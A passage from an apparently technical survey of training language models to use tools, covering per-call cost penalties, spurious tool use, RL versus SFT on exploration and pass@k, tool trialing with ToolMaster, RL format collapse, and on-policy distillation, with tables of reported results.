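| RL, no charge | 82.3 / 77 | 76.0 / 66 | 62.8 / 93 |
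| RL, fixed charge per call | 82.0 / 0 | 48.7 / 1 | 51.5 / 28 |
| RL, OTC | 82.7 / 0 | 50.2 / 2 | 42.2 / 23 |
| RL, gated penalty | 80.7 / 20 | 74.5 / 48 | 61.2 / 56 |

With the fixed charge and with OTC, the model almost completely stopped translating multiple-choice questions, including those it couldn't read. The policy trained with the fixed charge was bad at maximising even its own training reward, which deducted 0.1 per call. On low-resource multiple choice, it made almost no calls and earned about 0.48 (0.487 before the deduction). The gated policy made 0.95 calls per question and would have earned 0.745 − 0.095 = 0.65 under the same reward.

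The starting point probably explains much of this. The untrained model used the tool on hardly any of these questions, so it had little chance to learn that translation helped before the penalty discouraged tool use. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that a strong penalty early in training leads to a policy that avoids tools altogether. Zeng and colleagues added their penalty only after a model had learned to use its tool well, which may be why accuracy held up.

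The size of the penalty can also matter less than one would expect. Jayarao and colleagues varied it and found that every setting of the ungated penalties led to the same low level of tool use. GRPO can produce this result because it divides by the spread of rewards within each group. Suppose four attempts are all correct, three with one call and one with two. The attempt with the extra call gets an advantage of −1.73 and the others get +0.58, whether the penalty per call is 0.05 or 0.0001. These advantages are as large as those that separate right answers from wrong ones. DAPO avoids this case by skipping groups in which every answer is correct.

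On major languages, the policy trained with the gated penalty still made about 0.4 calls per question and scored 1.6 points lower than the untrained model, which made none. Jayarao and colleagues also report its best setting from a search over $K$ and $\lambda$, but its advantage on low-resource languages is far too big for that selection to explain. The advantage also held for nine languages absent from training. On multiple-choice questions in those languages, the gated policy kept 94% of the gain from free translation, while policies trained with the other penalties kept at most 12%.

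Other methods also try to keep the calls a model needs. *ToolVision* (2026) compares a model's attempts with and without tools before RL begins, then rewards successful tool use only on the questions where tools made a difference. *AdaTIR* (2026) adapts its penalty to problem difficulty. It reports 44.4% fewer calls on AIME 2024 and a 6.6-point gain in accuracy, while OTC lost accuracy on the same 1.5-billion-parameter base model. That comparison is uneven because OTC was allowed three calls per problem and AdaTIR one.

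### Calls made for the wrong reason

Counting calls can also fail to show why a model makes them. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 500 factual questions, which benefit from web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which benefit from Python. In each run they attached an irrelevant cue to one of the two sets. For one cue, they put a line that looked like a web index reference in front of every factual question.

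The model learned to treat the line as a cue to search. On GSM8K problems, where a web search is useless, it searched 0.9% of the time without the cue and 40.1% with it. An outcome-only reward did not penalize this, since a model can search, ignore the results and still answer correctly. The data contributed as much as the reward. In a test with a different cue, the effect largely vanished when 70% or fewer of the examples with the cue were factual questions. Demonstrations with the same correlation between cue and question type could presumably teach the same shortcut.

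Yang and colleagues removed it by having a language model judge whether each call was necessary. The reward became

$$r = r_{\text{task}} - 0.5\,n_{\text{unnecessary}},$$

where $r_{\text{task}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The search rate on GSM8K with the cue fell to 0.2%, and accuracy rose from 83.0% to 92.8%.

Unlike the break-even rule, this reward relies on a judge instructed to decide whether "a competent model" could answer without the tool, not whether the model being trained could. A small model that doesn't know the kettle's voltage would lose half a point for looking it up if the judge considered it common knowledge. The experiment couldn't have revealed this harm, because Yang and colleagues report the reward's effect only on mathematics problems, where the right number of searches is zero. Each result also comes from a single run of 30 training steps.

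Long, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Making Every Tool Call Count*, tie the judgement more closely to the model being trained. A teacher uses that model's own early attempts at a question to list the pieces of evidence the answer requires. RL then rewards the model for seeking and then extracting each piece, and penalizes calls that match nothing on the list or seek the same piece again. The list works well for identifying repeated and irrelevant calls, but it still doesn't account for the price of a call.

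### Responding to a change in price

All these rewards train the model for one fixed cost per call. If the search provider doubles its fee, the developer has to retrain the model or find another way to control how often it searches. The threshold in Sun and colleagues' probe is one such control. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.5 cut Qwen3-4B's calls from 0.76 to 0.58 per task without retraining. But the probe needs access to the model's activations, and the developer has to work out which threshold suits each fee.

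The prompt can also state the cost of a call. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) sets up a test of this by adding a stated cost, and in one variant the remaining budget, to the description of a search tool. The When2Tool results give reason to doubt that an ordinary model will respond well, since models told that tools were expensive skipped many of their most valuable calls. *CARE-PO* makes a related criticism, that controls applied only when the model is in use leave the training objective unchanged, so the model is never trained to work at any of the settings.

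A more promising approach would be to vary the penalty $c$ across training tasks, state it in the prompt and subtract the same amount from the reward. The model would then have a reason to take the stated penalty into account. To test whether it had learned more than a general reluctance to search, the developer could raise the stated penalty and check whether the model first drops the searches with the smallest gain.

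## Exploration: finding behaviour that no demonstration shows

"Exploration" has two meanings in work on tool use. A model explores during training when it tries strategies that its demonstrations don't contain and learns from the ones that work. It also explores when it tries out an unfamiliar tool during a task before relying on it.

Suppose the shop adds a tool called `issue_voucher`, which works for orders of any age. The human agents in the recordings never used it. When `refund` rejected an order older than thirty days, they apologised and closed the chat. In the first sense of exploration, an assistant might discover during training that a voucher settles these complaints. Exploration in the second sense happens after deployment, when the assistant might notice that the schema doesn't specify whether a voucher's value is in euros or cents, and make a test call to find out.

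### Why imitation doesn't search

A model that copied the demonstrations perfectly would make each choice as often as the demonstrators did. It would offer a voucher 5% of the time if 5% of the recorded agents had, and never if none had. A real model may still produce a voucher call occasionally, but SFT on demonstrations without vouchers lowers the probability of that call, even if a voucher would have pleased the customer. Filtering the demonstrations by outcome could raise the 5% to 100%, but it can't add a voucher call that no demonstration contains.

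A model trained on demonstrations can still outperform the demonstrators in limited ways. If they make occasional, unrelated mistakes, a model that always takes its most probable action will avoid most of them. It may also join the start of one demonstration to the end of another. But the loss does not favour these improvements over changes that make the result worse. Filtered SFT on the model's own attempts does search for better behaviour, because sampling produces new behaviour and a checker selects which attempts to train on.

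### The successes that RL has to find first

RL can reward a voucher call only after the model has made one. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, a group of $G$ attempts contains at least one success with probability $1-(1-p)^G$. GRPO compares attempts within a group, so it needs failures as well as successes, and the probability of having both is

$$1-(1-p)^G-p^G.$$

If the model succeeds on 0.1% of attempts, only about 0.8% of groups of eight attempts contain any success. At a 20% success rate, about 83% of groups contain both successes and failures. Even with 64 attempts per group, only 6% of groups contain a success on the 0.1% task. Such low rates are common when a task needs several unusual steps. If the right plan takes three calls and the model makes each with probability 10%, it completes the plan with probability 0.1%.

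*Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) describes this problem in agents that can operate a computer by clicking or by calling tools. The agent received one score per task, after up to 50 steps. Reinforcement learning on this score alone failed across a range of learning rates, penalties and task lengths. The untrained model never made a successful call to the harder tools, so training had none to reinforce. The researchers added a bonus for each successful call that changes something and doesn't repeat an earlier call in the same attempt. The bonus can reward a useful call even when the attempt fails overall, but only if the model makes that call.

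Choosing tasks carefully also helps. DAPO skips groups in which every attempt gets the same reward, and keeps sampling until it has a full batch of groups with mixed rewards. *SENTINEL* (2026) points out that such methods run out of useful tasks once the existing ones are all too easy or too hard, and generates new tasks instead. Demonstrations can also raise the success rate enough for RL to work, as the next section discusses.

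An earlier method, ETO (exploration-based trajectory optimisation; Song et al., 2024), gets a training signal even when every attempt fails. The agent first learns from expert demonstrations through SFT, then attempts the training tasks itself. Each failed attempt becomes the rejected side of a preference pair, with the expert's success on the same task as the preferred side. The agent trains on these pairs with DPO, then makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats.

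ETO uses exploration to find the agent's mistakes, but the better plan in each pair still comes from an expert, so if no expert ever issued a voucher, no pair would favour issuing one. Yuan and colleagues' branching method takes both sides of each pair from the model's own attempts, so it can favour an action that no demonstrator took, as long as some branch succeeds.

### Whether RL adds abilities or sharpens existing ones

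If RL learns only from the successes it samples, it might only make a model reliable at things it could already do occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. A problem that a model solves in 1% of attempts has a pass@256 of 92%, while one that it solves in 0.01% of attempts has a pass@256 of 2.5%. With large $k$, pass@k therefore shows which problems a model can solve in a realistic number of attempts.

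On mathematics, programming and questions about images, RL-trained models did better than the models they started from when each had one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In another run, RL raised single-attempt accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

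The result doesn't seem to come from lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 school arithmetic problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them.

SFT on a stronger model's reasoning had the opposite effect. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs scored well above its base model no matter how many attempts each was given. Imitation added abilities because the teacher already had them. DeepSeek-R1 had gone through RL, so this comparison doesn't show where the abilities first came from.

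According to Yang's summary in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (2026), ProRL, another 2025 project, argued in reply that RL does expand what a model can solve if training lasts long enough and covers diverse domains. Yang tested public models from both sides of the dispute, and the results weaken both cases. For four of the models that Yue and colleagues had used, the curves crossed as reported, but only one crossing was statistically supported, and it was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests. The limit on response length also mattered. One RL model showed no crossing at 8,000 tokens but a statistically supported one at 32,000, because the tighter limit cut off the base model's answers more often.

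Yang then gave ProRL's 1.5-billion-parameter model and its base model 128 attempts each at 1,060 competition problems, with the 32,000-token limit. The ProRL model scored 11.4 points higher than the base model with one attempt, but 2.1 points lower with 128. Yang's figures imply that it solved about 11 problems that the base model never solved, but never solved 33 that the base model did. On most of those 33, it repeatedly gave the same few wrong answers. Another 1.5-billion-parameter model showed a similar loss, but two 7-billion-parameter models showed no statistically supported loss. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports a similar balance for GRPO training, which made 5.4% of problems newly solvable and 6.3% no longer solvable. These tests used mathematics problems, so they don't rule out larger gains in other domains that ProRL trained on.

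Yang's most controlled comparison used copies of a single 1.5-billion-parameter model. Yang trained four copies with 100 GRPO updates on a pool of 8,000 problems, and another with SFT on the 1,405 of those problems that came with written solutions. Yang then tested them on 3,000 new problems, with up to 4,096 attempts at the hard ones. With one attempt, a typical GRPO model gained 23 points and the SFT model gained 12. The GRPO models fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and finished 10 to 17 problems behind it, though these final gaps were within the margin of error. The SFT model stayed ahead of the base model throughout and finished 24 problems ahead.

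The number of different answers per problem fell from 18.2 to about 4 after GRPO and to 8.6 after SFT. Changing the group size from 4 to 16 made little difference. The SFT model also trained on full solutions, while the GRPO models received only a check on each answer.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) proposes separating three effects that people in this dispute tend to merge: keeping rare solutions, making known solutions reliable, and discovering new ones. In these mathematics tests, RL clearly made known solutions more reliable. It also lost some rare solutions and found a smaller number of new ones. But most of these runs were short and the models small, so the results provide little evidence about what much longer training can discover.

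### Tests with tools

Yue and colleagues suggested that interaction over several turns might let RL go further. There is good reason to expect tools to make a difference. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) argues that a Python interpreter lets a model carry out solutions it would almost never write out correctly as text. For example, a long calculation may take thousands of correct tokens as text but only a few lines of code. This explains why having a tool helps, but it doesn't show whether RL teaches a model to use the tool in ways it never would have before.

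*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compared SFT and GRPO on the same 200 questions, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a search tool. Some questions needed two independent searches. In others, called bridge questions, the second search depended on the first. For example, the model had to find a film's director before looking up the director's nationality. The table shows how many of 100 test questions of each kind a model answered correctly at least once in 64 attempts.

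| Questions | Untrained | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no tools | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Bridge questions | 77 | 73 | 81 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL expands what an agent can do on bridge questions and that SFT narrows it. The evidence for expansion is weak. The RL model solved five bridge questions that the untrained model did not, and failed one that the untrained model solved. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur 22% of the time. Some of the five may not have been new, because a question that the untrained model solves in 1% of attempts has a 53% chance of going unsolved in 64 attempts. With a single attempt, the RL model did slightly worse than the untrained one (33.5% compared with 36.3%), which is surprising because RL rewards correct answers.

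The contrast between RL and SFT is stronger: nine bridge questions were solvable only after RL and one only after SFT. A split that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time, although each method had only one main training run. SFT also made the searches much less varied. Over 64 attempts at a bridge question, the untrained model used 40 different sequences of searches on average, the RL model 46 and the SFT model 15. The demonstrations came from annotations that identify the relevant paragraphs, so they probably contained few examples of what to try after a failed search. More varied demonstrations might have avoided some of the loss.

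Zhai and colleagues' analysis suggests that RL mostly shifted probability towards strategies the model already had. They also tried a bonus for retrieving new combinations of paragraphs, but the model trained with it gained only four bridge questions and lost three.

*KARL* (2026) reports larger gains for search agents trained with RL from GLM 4.5 Air. On a set of biomedical questions, the trained agent's best score in two attempts exceeded the untrained model's best in sixteen. For another task, the researchers left out of RL the training questions that the untrained model had failed in all sixteen attempts, yet the trained agent solved 37.2% of them at least some of the time. But a model that solves a question 5% of the time has a 44% chance of failing it sixteen times in a row, so the untrained model would also have solved some of these questions if tested again. Sixteen attempts may also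 be too few to show whether the untrained model would overtake the trained one, since in most of Yang's tests where the base model overtook its RL version, it needed more than that.

Zhu and colleagues found that on four tasks, including BFCL's multi-turn tests, RL-trained agents with enough turns kept their lead as the number of attempts grew. They also found that, in a computer terminal, the untrained model was nearly as likely to produce the RL model's individual actions as its own, but far less likely to produce the RL model's complete successful trajectories.

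The two sides are easier to reconcile on long tasks, where making known steps more reliable can look very much like a new ability. Suppose a task takes twenty steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time. It completes the task in about 0.08% of attempts. If RL raises each step to 95%, the model succeeds in about 36%, even though it could already do every step before RL. Greater reliability doesn't help with a step the model never tries, such as the voucher call. And at a success rate of 0.08%, RL would need shorter tasks or partial rewards to get started.

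### Copying an algorithm that explores

Exploration during a task is different, because a demonstrator can show it. The simplest test is the multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines with unknown average payouts. The player has to divide a limited number of plays between trying machines and using the best one found so far. A standard solution, the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, chooses the machine $a$ with the highest value of

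$$Q_t(a) + C\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_t(a)}},$$

where $Q_t(a)$ is the machine's average payout so far, $N_t(a)$ is the number of times the player has tried it, $t$ is the total number of plays and $C$ sets how much to explore.

Suppose the shop can choose between two search providers. The first has given a useful result in 70% of 40 searches and the second in 50% of 4. With $C = 0.5$, the first scores 0.85 and the second 0.99, so UCB tries the second again despite its lower average. UCB chooses using only the results so far, whereas the expert in Ortega and colleagues' experiment already knew which option was best. A model that copies UCB can therefore learn how to find the best option.

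*EVOLvE* (2024) fine-tuned language models on bandit games played by the UCB algorithm. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) did the same, using either UCB's choices alone or its choices and reasoning. According to *When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the models in *EVOLvE* generalised to new payout distributions within the same class of bandits, and SFT worked better than RL in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* on the kind of task used in training. A bonus for exploring brought the RL models in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* closer to UCB.

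Chen and colleagues compared the two methods in more detail. For SFT, they gave Qwen2.5 models 32,000 examples of calculating the UCB values and picking the machine with the highest. For RL, they tried several rewards, including the payouts and a reward of 1 for matching UCB's choice. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model on five-armed bandits over 300 plays, although training covered only the first 50. The last column gives the share of 64 games in which the player never chose the best machine after play 150.

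| Player | Best machine chosen | Best machine abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 63.1% | 0% |
| UCB | 80.6% | 4.7% |
| SFT on UCB's play | 81.3% | 6.2% |
| RL on payouts | 79.8% | 4.7% |
| RL for matching UCB | 85.7% | 9.4% |

SFT copied UCB well. Chen and colleagues warn that trained models tend to give up on options too early, but the SFT model did so in four games, compared with three for UCB. The evidence for their warning is stronger for the model rewarded for matching UCB. Its reasoning usually described a formula that replaced $\log t$ with the logarithm of the number of times it had tried that particular machine. In the real formula, the bonus for a neglected machine keeps growing until the player tries it again. The changed formula keeps the bonus constant, so one unlucky start can rule out a good machine for ever.

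How well the copied exploration transferred depended on the examples. The SFT model trained on payouts that could be positive or negative followed UCB closely in every environment tested. The one trained on payouts of 0 or 1 followed it only on similar machines, because it made arithmetic mistakes with negative numbers, which its examples did not include. The model rewarded for matching UCB performed better when payouts could be negative. The SFT model's problem looks like a gap in its demonstrations, and a developer could add examples with negative payouts or give the model a calculator.

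Learning by trial alone was not enough for the 3-billion-parameter model. It made no progress when RL rewarded it based on how good each chosen machine really was, but it did learn from UCB, either through SFT or through the reward for matching UCB's choices.

### Trying out unfamiliar tools

Gao, Huang and colleagues (January 2026) applied the same idea to real tools in *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction*, with a method called ToolMaster. They prompted DeepSeek-V3.1 to test the available tools with sample inputs before starting on the user's request, and to correct itself when a call failed. They used the successful trajectories that followed these instructions for SFT on 1,500 requests. They then ran GRPO on another 800 requests, rewarding correct format and answers that a judge model accepted.

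The table shows the share of requests that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved on StableToolBench, a test with many kinds of tools, after different parts of its training.

| Training | Solved |
|---|---|
| None | 43.4% |
| SFT, self-correction but no trials | 55.4% |
| SFT with trials | 59.7% |
| RL without SFT | 58.5% |
| SFT on ordinary successful trajectories, then RL | 61.5% |
| SFT with trials, then RL | 66.4% |

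Adding trials to the SFT data raised the score by 4.3 points before any RL, so imitation alone can teach a useful habit of testing tools. RL then added another 6.7 points. RL without SFT scored about the same as SFT with trials, and 7.9 points lower than the two combined. The trials also helped when RL followed, since replacing them with ordinary demonstrations lowered the score by 4.9 points. That replacement also removed the demonstrations of self-correction, so the trials may not account for the whole drop.

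Trials should matter most with tools unlike those in training, and the results partly support this. ToolMaster's advantage over the version trained on ordinary trajectories was larger on questions that needed at least one unfamiliar tool than on questions that needed only familiar ones. The version trained on ordinary trajectories also tended to call tools similar to those in its training, while ToolMaster called familiar and unfamiliar tools about equally often.

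On a film database with tools absent from training, ToolMaster raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 69% to 86%, while SFT on ordinary trajectories lowered it to 65%. The newer Qwen3-8B already handled new tools well and had less to gain, rising only from 79% to 82%.

Gao and colleagues didn't compare the methods with equal numbers of calls, so some of the benefit may come simply from making more calls. Trials also take time and money, and they use up turns. Zhu and colleagues made RL-trained agents less dependent on a generous turn limit by varying the limit across training tasks and stating it in the prompt. With a quarter of the usual turns, this training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on BFCL's multi-turn tests from 2.5% to 8.5%. With all the turns, the score hardly changed. The same approach might teach an assistant to test a tool only when it has turns to spare, though they didn't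 study such trials.

Some tools are also unsafe to try out. The shop's assistant can safely test `get_order` with a known order number, but a test call to `refund` pays out real money. Gao and colleagues recommend safeguards or an isolated test environment for tools that change data. Demonstrations can teach the distinction by showing the assistant trying tools that only read data and asking the developer or a colleague about the others. For `issue_voucher`, the simplest fix is to state in the schema whether the value is in euros or cents, so the assistant has no reason to experiment.

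## Combining demonstrations with preference and reward training

Most developers run SFT first and RL afterwards, sometimes with preference training in between. In ToolMaster's results, which are typical, SFT followed by RL scored higher than either did alone.

SFT helps RL mainly by producing a model that succeeds often enough to learn from its own attempts. Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, tested Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on BFCL's multi-turn tasks. It solved 3.5% of them before SFT and 16.8% after. If all the tasks were equally hard, a group of eight attempts at a task would include at least one success 25% of the time before SFT and 77% after.

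DPO also usually uses the SFT model as its reference, so the preference loss adjusts behaviour that SFT has already taught. An RL-trained model can in turn supply demonstrations for another round of SFT, and Lin, Sang and colleagues took their reasoning examples from such a model. But a stage can undo what an earlier one taught, or leave the model able to learn little from the next.

### When RL destroys the call format

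Hao and colleagues found that RL can leave a small model unable to make calls at all. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on 300 multi-turn BFCL tasks, giving a reward of 1 only when the whole conversation was right. To follow what went wrong, they sorted the models' outputs into four states:

- A healthy tool call is complete and fits the schema.
- A healthy response is an ordinary message without any tool markup.
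- Polluted text mixes the two, for example in a message to the customer that contains an unfinished call.
- Collapsed output has no content. Typically, the model writes the marker that opens a tool call and then immediately the marker that ends its turn.

At first, the 1.5-billion-parameter model kept tool calls and messages apart. Then stray control tokens spread into its messages, and eventually most of its outputs collapsed. Hao and colleagues trace the failure to these tokens, which had become far too probable, but they don't establish why RL favours them. GRPO's coarse signal may contribute, because it also reinforces control tokens that had nothing to do with an attempt's success.

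They then tried several ways of adding supervision. The table shows percentage scores at the end of training. ACEBench, the benchmark that expects Python-style calls, appears twice because they also ran it in the format used in training.

| Training | 1.5B, BFCL multi-turn | 1.7B, BFCL multi-turn | 1.5B, ACEBench, training format | 1.5B, ACEBench, new format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 12.5 | 31.6 | 26.0 |
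| GRPO | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 24.8 |
| SFT | 16.8 | 20.0 | 24.1 | 0.0 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 17.3 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 0.0 |
| GRPO, with a correct trajectory in each group | 1.5 | 0.0 | 23.2 | 25.8 |
| GRPO, with hints in some attempts | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 22.5 |
| GRPO interleaved with SFT | 20.0 | 23.3 | 21.6 | 8.8 |
| The same, with written reflections | 25.8 | 19.5 | 25.8 | 12.0 |

SFT before RL kept the smaller model stable, although RL then added only half a point. The larger model improved for a while and then collapsed, even with SFT first. Hao and colleagues attribute this to a format mismatch. During RL, each of Qwen3's turns began with an empty reasoning block, which the SFT demonstrations lacked. SFT therefore seems to prevent collapse only if it teaches exactly the format that RL will use.

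Interleaving SFT with RL worked for both models. After each round of RL, the researchers ran SFT on correct solutions to the tasks where every attempt had failed. GRPO learns nothing from those tasks, so SFT lets the model learn from them while also reinforcing the format. In the version with reflections, GPT-5-mini also wrote an analysis of the model's attempts, and the model trained on that text too.

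Placing correct trajectories from another source directly into GRPO's groups, as if the model had sampled them, did not help. LUFFY, an earlier method of this kind, adjusts the weights of such trajectories. A 0.6-billion-parameter model trained with LUFFY did not collapse in *STAR*'s experiments.

The last column shows that the stability came at the expense of performance in the new format. After SFT, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored zero in that format, compared with 26.0 before any training. The model that had collapsed under GRPO still scored 24.8, so it had kept its original abilities but could no longer express them in the training format. Interleaved training produced a score between these two. No trained model beat the untrained one on ACEBench in either format, so the gains on BFCL did not carry over to other tools. The study didn't try varying the call format across the demonstrations,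 an obvious remedy suggested in the section on format.

Collapse is not inevitable. In the Fission-GRPO experiments, plain GRPO greatly improved Qwen3-8B on the same BFCL group. Hao and colleagues used much smaller models, few tasks and a very weak penalty for drifting from the reference model, all of which may have made collapse more likely.

### Which tool habits survive RL

A model can keep its format through RL and still stop using tools. In *ImagineAgent*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried RL without SFT on an agent that analyses images. Its tool calls became steadily rarer, so they added a round of training on demonstrations before RL. In *PRIOR*, Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that demonstrations full of tool calls can also lead to a decline in tool use.

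They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct two tools, one that enlarges part of an image and one that runs Python code. They built three SFT datasets of 2,000 trajectories with similar total lengths. In each, 500 trajectories used no tools, and the other 1,500 made one call, two or three calls, or at least four, depending on the dataset. All three models then got the same 32 GRPO updates, with a reward for correct answers only. The table shows results on 6,431 test questions. "Benefit of tools" is accuracy with the tools available minus accuracy without them.

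| Calls per tool-using demonstration | Questions with a tool call, after SFT | Questions with a tool call, after RL | Accuracy after RL | Benefit of tools, after SFT | Benefit of tools, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.7% | 75.0% | 67.7% | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| 2–3 | 58.5% | 20.8% | 67.7% | −14.7 | −2.9 |
| 4 or more | 50.6% | 5.4% | 66.2% | −20.1 | −2.7 |

Hu and colleagues explain the pattern with an idealised model of RL on a single question. Let $I$ be the probability that an attempt uses a tool, $C$ the success rate of attempts that do, and $D$ the success rate of those that don't. Overall accuracy is then $A = IC + (1-I)D$. If the probability of each trajectory grows in proportion to its reward minus $A$, adding up the tool-using trajectories gives

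$$\frac{dI}{dt} = I(C - A) = I(1-I)(C-D).$$

RL increases tool use only while attempts that use the tool succeed more often than attempts that don't. Suppose the shop assistant searches in half of its attempts at a question, and answers correctly in 40% of those attempts and 60% of the others. RL then makes it search less often, even if better queries would have made searching worthwhile. This is the break-even rule from the section on cost, with a price of zero and the model's current skill at using its tools.

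The equation also explains why the model trained on single calls kept calling tools. The calls neither hurt nor improved its accuracy, so an outcome-only reward didn't discourage them. Tool use can therefore survive RL without being useful.

Because the datasets had similar total lengths, demonstrations with more calls had less room for reasoning before each call. This reasoning averaged 623 tokens in the single-call set and 161 in the set with four or more calls. To test whether its length mattered, Hu and colleagues selected demonstrations from the set with four or more calls by their average length of reasoning before a call. They repeated smaller selections more often, so that most of the models were trained on about the same number of tokens.

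| Demonstrations kept from the set with four or more calls | Accuracy after RL |
|---|---|
| All | 66.2% |
| Longest reasoning per call, 25% of tokens | 69.8% |
| Random, 25% of tokens | 66.7% |
| Random, but matched to the selection in source, tool, calls and length | 68.4% |
| Most reasoning in total, 25% of tokens | 65.2% |
| Longest reasoning per call, 50% of tokens | 67.9% |
| The same 50%, with half of that reasoning deleted | 65.9% |

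The best selection gained 3.5 points and the matched random selection gained 2.2, so most of the gain came from the kinds of trajectory selected. The remaining 1.4 points are more plausibly an effect of the reasoning. Stronger evidence for that effect is that deleting reasoning from otherwise identical demonstrations lowered accuracy by 2.1 points, though the drop may also reflect harm from training on text with gaps.

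The selection improved how the model used its tools without consistently increasing how often it called them. Access to tools raised accuracy by 1.2 points after the selection, but lowered it by 2.7 points for the model trained on all the demonstrations. In a sample of mathematics problems, the share of successful code results that the model used correctly rose from 41.9% to 71.3%, according to a judge model. These results come from one model with simple tools that return images or calculations. For the shop, they suggest writing demonstrations that include each lookup and explain what it is meant to find out.

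### When more SFT leaves less for RL

The amount of SFT matters too. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics for 2 or 32 passes over the data, then applied the same RL to both versions. They also trained Qwen3-8B for τ-bench's customer-service tasks.

| SFT | 4B, average before RL | 4B, average after RL | 8B, τ-bench retail after RL | 8B, τ-bench airline after RL |
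|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 9.1 | 17.0 | 78.3 | 16.1 |
| Excessive | 10.0 | 14.9 | 70.3 | 19.9 |
| Excessive, then repaired | 5.4 | 17.5 | 77.0 | 17.5 |

On mathematics, the checkpoint with excessive SFT scored higher than the one with moderate SFT before RL, but lower after it. Excessive SFT had left very little randomness in the model's choice of tokens. The entropy of its predictions, which measures how spread out they are, was 0.024, compared with 0.184 after moderate SFT. GRPO trains a model by comparing its attempts at the same problem, so nearly identical attempts provide little training signal.

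The repair averages the model's weights with those of the model before SFT, then restores the original values of the small share of neurons that contribute most to the overconfident predictions. Averaging alone brought the final score back to 17.0, the same as stopping after two passes, so the repair is mainly useful to a developer who has only the overtrained model and the model before SFT. On τ-bench, excessive SFT lowered the score on retail tasks by 8 points but led to the best score on airline tasks, so the evidence for tool use is mixed.

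The choice of imitation loss can also affect how much RL improves the model later. A student model can learn from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of only the token the teacher wrote. Forward KL weights the mismatch by the teacher's probabilities, so it penalizes the student for neglecting anything the teacher might write. Reverse KL weights it by the student's own probabilities, so it penalizes the student for writing things the teacher wouldn't, but lets it drop all but one of the teacher's options. *STAR* compared the two on a 0.6-billion-parameter model. ACEBench scores before RL were similar, at 36.8 with forward KL and 35.3 with reverse KL, but RL then added 13.2 points to the forward KL version and 6.0 to the reverse KL version. The gains on BFCL were much closer, at 2.0 and 1.2 points.

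A developer therefore can't use SFT scores to pick the best starting checkpoint for RL. Short RL trials from several checkpoints are more informative, but they take more compute.

### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation combines a feature of each method. As in RL, the student makes its own attempts. As in SFT, a teacher provides a signal for every token. The form popularised by Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* in October 2025 gives each token $y_t$ that the student writes the advantage

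$$\hat A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_\theta$ the student. Averaged over the student's own samples, this is the reverse KL with a minus sign, so maximising it moves the student towards the teacher in the situations the student reaches.

Suppose the student writes 4471 instead of 4417, and that each number is a single token. The student gave 4471 a probability of 20% and the teacher gives it 0.1%, so the token's advantage is $\log(0.001/0.2) \approx -5.3$. When the student later copies a price correctly, with a probability of 90% compared with the teacher's 98%, the advantage is about +0.09. GRPO would have given both tokens the same negative advantage. The teacher computes all its probabilities in a single pass over the student's text, without generating any text itself.

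This signal is cheap compared with rewards. Thinking Machines Lab quotes these figures from the Qwen3 technical report, for an 8-billion-parameter student without tools.

| Training after SFT | GPU hours | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.0% | 55.6% |
| RL | 17,920 | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| On-policy distillation | 1,800 | 74.4% | 63.3% |

In its own experiment, Thinking Machines Lab raised a similar model's score on AIME 2024 from 60% to 70% in about 150 steps. Extrapolating from smaller SFT runs, it estimates that further SFT would have needed 9 to 30 times as much computation to reach 70%. In another experiment, it trained a model with RL and then distilled the trained model back into the original. The distillation took 50 to 100 times less computation than the RL.

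None of these comparisons counts the resources used to produce the teacher. In the last one, RL had to discover the better strategy before the student could copy it. On-policy distillation is an efficient way to transfer an ability that some model already has, but it saves resources only for developers who have a suitable teacher.

Training on the student's own attempts does not always beat training on recorded trajectories. *STAR* compared its forward-KL distillation, which uses trajectories written by the teacher, with GKD, which trains on the student's attempts and adds a reward. Forward-KL distillation scored higher on BFCL (49.8 versus 47.3) and slightly lower on ACEBench (39.0 versus 40.1). Both benchmarks consist largely of short tasks, where compounding errors matter least.

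### What distillation does to agents

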